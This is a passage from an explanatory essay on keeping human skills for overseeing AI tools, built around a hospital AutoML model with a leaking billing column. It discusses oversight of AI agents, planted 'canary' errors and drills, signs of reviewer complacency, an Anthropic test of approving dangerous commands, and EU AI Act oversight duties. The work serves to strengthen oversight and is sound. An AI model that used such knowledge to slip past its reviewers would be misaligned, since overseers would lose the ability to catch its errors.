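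People may also stop reading the prompts. The NovaClass users who ignored an explanation were using the tool for the first time, and Anthropic's testers became much less likely to refuse a dangerous command as a session went on. An analyst who has to answer the same prompt every month for two years might paste in last month's answer, a situation nobody in the meal experiments faced.

This is a good argument against asking people to approve everything, but a weaker one against asking a few important questions. Claude Code users, for instance, seem to consider plans more carefully than individual permission requests. An AutoML tool could ask about columns only when the data change or a score jumps, and let experts turn off the questions they routinely answer well. It could leave out prompts about tree depth, since the analyst is unlikely to choose better than the search.

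### Two designs applied to the leaked field

Suppose the AutoML tool makes the hospital analyst choose an algorithm before it shows a recommendation. The analyst might pick logistic regression, then see that a large set of trees reached an AUC of 0.98, and would probably conclude that trees are better. The prompt would have made them think about which algorithm to use instead of whether to keep the billing field, which would stay in the model.

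The same design works much better if the tool asks the analyst which five columns should matter most and what score to expect. The analyst might list age, earlier stays, diagnoses, length of stay and number of medicines, and guess an AUC of 0.75. When the tool shows the follow-up billing code at the top and a score of 0.98, the analyst can see that both answers were wrong. The analyst could still explain this away by assuming that sicker patients get more follow-up bills. To make that harder, the tool could ask when clerks fill in the column. The analyst may have to phone someone to find out, but the answer would expose the leak.

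An interface like ATMSeer probably wouldn't expose it. Its three levels show algorithms, their variants and their settings, but not which columns a model uses. Nearly every algorithm would score extremely well because they can all use the billing field. One of the experts who worked with Wang and colleagues took consistently high scores as a reason to prefer an algorithm, and the analyst could make the same inference here. Steering the search might make matters worse by directing it towards the models that exploit the field best.

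Letting the analyst switch columns off as easily as algorithms would be a small change, but it would make steering much more useful. The analyst could remove the billing code and see the best AUC fall from 0.98 to around 0.7. They would then know to ask the ward clerk about that column before the hospital used the model. The drop alone wouldn't prove that the column was a leak, since a legitimate measurement can also be very informative.

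## Which skills to keep, and how organisations can keep them

Most skills people have lost to machines are no great loss. Few people can still find a square root on paper, and hardly anyone misses the skill. Practice takes time that people could spend learning something more useful, so an organisation needs a reason to have its staff keep a skill.

### The case for letting skills go

Calculators are the usual example of a harmless tool. In the two meta-analyses of classroom studies mentioned earlier, they improved pupils' calculation and problem-solving. Margondai and colleagues, who cite both meta-analyses, also give writing as an example. Few people now think that literacy has weakened the human mind, although Plato objected to writing on similar grounds.

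A smaller study suggests that the effect of a calculator depends on what pupils already know. Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz tested primary-school pupils after a class period of multiplication problems. According to Education Week (2008), using a calculator first made no difference to pupils who already knew some multiplication, but those who struggled did worse afterwards. In Vanderbilt University's *Calculator + math skills = A-OK* (2008), Rittle-Johnson concludes that children should first learn to work out answers themselves, and that calculators are fine after that. In *EEF publishes new review of evidence on Maths teaching*, the Education Endowment Foundation similarly advises that primary pupils should use calculators regularly but not every day, and that older pupils should have them more often so that they can decide when to use one.

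The largest set of reassuring results concerns older adults. *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) combined 57 observational studies of 411,430 people with an average age of about 69. People who used digital technology had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment (odds ratio 0.42, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.52). If 20% of non-users were impaired, about 10% of users would be. Users also had a 26% lower rate of cognitive decline. These differences remained after the researchers allowed for health and socioeconomic status. In a later summary, Benge and Scullin (2026) explain that they also checked whether collecting a study's data with digital technology affected the results, since this could have favoured people who were used to it.

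Neither result settles the matter for delegated judgement. A calculator gives the right answer to whatever is keyed in, so a pupil rarely needs arithmetic to catch its mistakes. The hospital analyst needs skill to catch an AutoML tool's mistakes, because the tool can return a useless model with an excellent score. The studies of older adults measured general cognitive health, and a cognitively healthy data scientist can still miss a leaking column. Causation in those studies could also run the other way, since people whose memory is failing may give up their devices.

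Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI might differ from earlier tools because it takes over the composition of ideas as well as storage and calculation. They call this a hypothesis, and there is little evidence for it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that overseeing AI agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires. Part of their evidence is a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Margondai and colleagues treat the same study as suggestive at most, because it had only 54 participants and a published comment has since documented problems with its analysis.

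### Whether a human check adds anything

In software, people can no longer assume that a human reviewer adds value. AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories, and automated checks can catch many faults before a person sees them. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, the automated reviewer blocked most of the dangerous commands, while most of the human testers let theirs through.

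The earlier rule for when a check is worth its cost still applies here, but only the faults that the person finds and nothing else does should count. Suppose again that 2% of models have a serious fault and that finding one saves the hospital $10,000. If free automated checks already catch half of these faults, 1% of models still have one. A thorough human check that finds 80% of the remaining faults is then worth $80 but costs $100, so the hospital should drop it. A shorter check that costs $20 pays for itself if it finds a fifth of the remaining faults. The analyst is most likely to find that many by asking questions that software can't answer, such as at what point in the process a clerk fills in a field.

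Mitchell and colleagues consider a broader objection, that well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They reply that the objection relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. The legal requirement is a good reason to have a competent overseer, but it doesn't show that the overseer will catch errors.

### Four conditions for keeping a skill

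An organisation has a good reason to pay for keeping a skill if all four of these conditions hold:

- **Someone must answer for the result.** A chart that an analyst makes out of curiosity can be wrong without much harm. A list that decides which patients get a phone call can't.
- **The recommender can fail in ways that other checks miss.** A check that finds the fault too late to prevent the harm counts as missing it.
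- **People need the skill to notice or repair the failure.** Being able to write a sorting algorithm from memory is little help in finding out why a risk score is wrong.
- **People can't relearn the skill, or hire someone who has it, in time.** If a consultant can solve the problem before it does much damage, the organisation can do without its own expert.

If one condition isn't met, the organisation can probably stop maintaining the skill. A skill that nobody needs for noticing or repairing failures isn't worth keeping for oversight, even if it would be slow to relearn.

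Tomašev and colleagues list traits of a task that make these conditions easier to judge, including verifiability (how easily someone can confirm the result) and reversibility (how far someone can undo its effects). A coding agent's choice of chart colours scores high on both. Its choice of login system for a page of patient records scores low on both, because a weak login looks much like a strong one and the theft of a record can't be undone.

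The table applies the four conditions to the hospital.

| Condition | Tuning hyperparameters by hand | Choosing a metric | Spotting data leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone must answer for the result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other checks miss the failure | Rarely; bad settings usually lower the score | Yes; the checks use a metric too | Often; leakage raises the score |
| People need the skill to notice or repair it | Rarely; they can run another tool | Yes | Yes, along with knowledge of the records |
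| Relearning or hiring would take too long | No | Yes, if nothing reveals the mistake | Yes, if nothing reveals the mistake |
| Keep the skill? | Probably not | Probably | Probably |

Analysts can probably do without the skill of tuning models by hand. If the tool chose poor settings, a second tool running overnight would probably find better ones. If all these tools disappeared, the analyst could manage with default settings for a few weeks while learning to tune. A company that builds AutoML tools would need to keep the skill, but a hospital that only uses them wouldn't.

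The choice of metric depends on how much worse it is to miss a patient than to make a wasted call, which depends partly on what the hospital values. Tomašev and colleagues observe that when success is a matter of preference, a person typically has to specify what counts as good. A recommender could ask the right questions and work out a suitable metric from the answers, but someone would still need to understand enough to answer them and to recognise when the metric doesn't match what the hospital wanted.

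Software can help spot leakage by flagging columns that almost determine the target, and comparing predictions with outcomes will expose a bad leak after a month. If the hospital discharges 1,000 patients in that month and 100 of them return, the imperfect but useful model described earlier would have flagged about 60 of those 100, while the leaking model would have flagged almost none. By the time the comparison reveals the fault, the nurses will have missed about 60 people they could have phoned.

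Analysts may not relearn this skill in time, even though they could learn the definition of leakage in an afternoon, because people start relearning only when they notice that they need to. Staff at the accounting firm noticed when balance sheets didn't match, and recovery still took about two years.

#### Learning a skill once and keeping it

A skill can be worth learning even if it isn't worth keeping. An analyst who tunes a few decision trees by hand sees how a model can memorise its training data, which could help them judge validation scores later. The calculator study is consistent with this, since pupils who already knew some multiplication weren't harmed by the tool. A hospital could reasonably have new analysts tune models by hand for a month and then never ask them to do it again. It is an open question whether this improves their judgement of a tool's models.

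#### Who needs to have it

The hospital needs some of its staff to have the skill, but not everyone who uses the tool. The accounting firm relied on one person to keep up with the rules and lost most of its remaining knowledge when that person left, so two people is a sensible minimum. Tomašev and colleagues also ask how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They expect the answer to vary with the task and with how much errors matter. For example, two experts might be enough for one monthly model but far too few for 50 coding agents.

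Each hospital may sensibly decide to hire an expert if it ever needs one. But if every hospital does this and none trains juniors, there will eventually be few experts to hire, a problem that no single organisation can see from its own position.

### Regular work without the tool

Mitchell and colleagues collect many measures for keeping overseers attentive and skilled. Their position paper has no experiment of its own, so they support these measures with arguments and earlier research on related problems. One measure is for people to do the underlying task regularly without AI. This should help individuals judge the AI's work and keep the organisation from reaching a point where nobody understands the task well enough to oversee it.

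In 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert that encouraged airlines to promote manual flying where appropriate. But the pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires than with the controls. Flying by hand helps with this thinking only if pilots have to do it themselves.

This suggests that building a whole model by hand every few months would be a poor use of the hospital's time, since much of it would go on tuning. Instead, before anyone opens the tool, the data scientist could take the exported table and write down when each column gets its value, which metric suits the phone calls and how to split the stays. This might take two hours, and it exercises the skills the hospital most needs to keep. Unlike the interface prompts described earlier, it works with any tool.

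How much unaided work people need is unclear. Arthur and colleagues found in their meta-analysis that skills decline without use, so some practice should help. But the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study kept doing many examinations without AI, and their detection rate still fell. If their performance really declined, frequent unaided work was not enough to prevent it, and more repetition might not help if the cause was lower motivation. The Norwegian doctors, however, showed no significant decline after the AI was removed.

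### Drills and tests with planted faults

Ordinary work offers few chances to find a serious fault. At the fault rate assumed earlier, the analyst would encounter one about every four years. Quarterly drills with two faulty tables each would provide 32 faults in the same period.

The hospital could build these drills from old tables whose faults it already understands. One might contain a leaking column, another might have the same patient in both the training and test data, and several should have no faults. The analyst would review the tool's recommendation for each table and learn the answer immediately, which isn't possible with real models. Bainbridge warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the drills should vary and teach general habits, such as asking when each column gets its value.

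Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an AI agent's real output. If the overseer misses one, the organisation can respond with a break, a change of task or retraining. Canaries measure how carefully people check when they aren't expecting a test. Unlike drills, they can do harm if a colleague doesn't remove them in time. The hospital could plant a leaking column in a copy of the monthly report and keep the real call list separate.

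An organisation also needs to find out whether people can do the work alone. Once a year, the hospital could give the analyst an unfamiliar table without the tool's report and ask for a metric, a split and a list of suspicious columns. The accounting firm's managers never tested their staff this way, so they learned about the loss from clients and the tax office.

Watching how people use the tool is cheaper but harder to interpret. Mitchell and colleagues suggest three warning signs:

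- The time spent on each review falls while the approval rate stays the same.
- The reviewer disagrees with the agent less often as time passes or as the work becomes more complex.
- The reviewer no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise.

Any of these could also have an innocent cause. A skilled reviewer may get faster, and people have less reason to disagree with a better agent. Planted errors can help show whether the cause is innocent. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse it to judge performance. They also warn of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop working once people have a reason to game it. For example, an analyst whose manager counts minutes spent on reviews could leave a report open without reading it.

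Researchers have planted faults to measure vigilance, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, but that experiment didn't test whether repeated drills preserve skill. Pilots train regularly in simulators, yet the pilots Casner studied still struggled with some of the thinking that manual flight requires. This suggests that regular drills won't protect skills that the drills leave out. It doesn't show that simulator training fails, because the pilots might have done much worse without it.

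### Rotation and incentives

Rotation can mean moving people between different tasks or between aided and unaided versions of the same task. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both, to reduce fatigue and to keep people from surrendering their judgement to an agent. They also recommend enforced breaks and shifts, so that no one has to oversee a long task alone. An advantage of all these measures is that they don't depend on overseers noticing their own fatigue.

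In a small team, rotation would also keep knowledge from collecting in one person. If the analyst and the data scientist took turns reviewing the monthly model, each could look for things the other had stopped noticing. But each would review only six models a year, so rotation may spread the skill without giving either of them enough practice to keep it strong. The Polish centres already alternated between days with and without AI, so their results are a reason for caution about this kind of rotation too.

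People also need a reason to use the skill. Mitchell and colleagues propose separating the person who checks an output from anyone who benefits from its approval, removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and rewarding good oversight. If the analyst's manager counts the number of models put into service, every objection makes the analyst look less productive, and drills won't change that. These changes affect people's willingness to check more than their ability, so they would most help someone like the trusting checker described earlier, who recognises faults but rarely objects.

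### Work for juniors

Drills and rotation help people who already have a skill. Newcomers still have to acquire it, and the routine tasks they used to learn from are often the easiest to delegate. An organisation can reserve some of these tasks for juniors, but it has to choose them carefully, because a beginner will make mistakes that a tool would have avoided.

The task traits that Tomašev and colleagues list for deciding how to delegate can also help organisations choose training tasks. A good training task has low stakes, reversible effects, and results that someone can check soon. At the hospital, a junior could build a model by hand that predicts which patients will miss routine appointments next week. The clinic would know within days whether the predictions were right, and a bad one would lead to little more than an unnecessary reminder. The readmission model is a worse place to start,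 because its results take a month to arrive and its mistakes affect sicker patients.

The experiments on newcomers suggest giving juniors tasks they can almost do alone. Shen and Tamkin's programmers, who already knew Python, learned more about the new library without AI. The BCG consultants who could barely code learned no more without ChatGPT than with it. A junior who is completely lost may therefore need instruction before unaided practice helps.

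Seniors also have to make it easy for juniors to speak up. Tomašev and colleagues describe the "authority gradient", a term from aviation for differences in experience or authority large enough to impede communication. A junior who notices an odd column may say nothing if a senior colleague has already praised the model. The same gap can lead seniors to overestimate what juniors know and give them incomplete instructions.

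Reserving work in this way is expensive in the short term. The junior takes longer than the tool, a senior has to review the result, and the junior may leave for another employer once trained. The experiments above support unaided practice for learning a new technical skill over about an hour, but they don't show whether juniors trained this way are better at overseeing a recommender several years later.

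### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

European law will require some organisations to have competent overseers. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the AI Act's current rule on human oversight of high-risk systems. These include AI used in fields such as employment and education, and AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices. An AutoML tool isn't high-risk merely because it picks an algorithm, but the readmission model might be if it formed part of a medical device.

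Providers (the organisations that develop a system and put it on the market or into service) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the system's output automatically;
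- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system or bring it to a safe stop.

A hospital that develops its own high-risk model and puts it into service under its own name would count as the provider, so it would have these design duties. The Act generally requires two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for other high-risk systems.

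The requirement about automation bias is unusual because it concerns a psychological tendency. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also examines the difficulty of enforcing a duty to enable awareness. Awareness alone may achieve little. In the flight-simulation experiments described earlier, researchers warned participants that the automation was not completely reliable, but those whose automation performed consistently still missed many of its failures.

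These duties don't apply yet. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety legislation.

Article 14 doesn't mention maintaining skill. It requires a design that lets overseers detect anomalies, but doesn't require them to practise without the system, pass a test or catch any particular share of faults. Other articles only partly fill this gap. Article 26 (on artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could reasonably read this as a continuing duty, since an overseer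 who loses that competence no longer meets the requirement. But the article sets no interval for checking, and the amended Article 4 on AI literacy (also on artificialintelligenceact.eu) says that organisations don't have to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual.

Some deployers, including public bodies, must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this assessment must describe the human oversight measures, and that deployers must update it if they consider that something in it has changed. A gradual decline in an overseer's ability to spot a leaking column is less obvious than a new overseer or approval procedure, and a hospital that never tests for it would have no reason to update the assessment.
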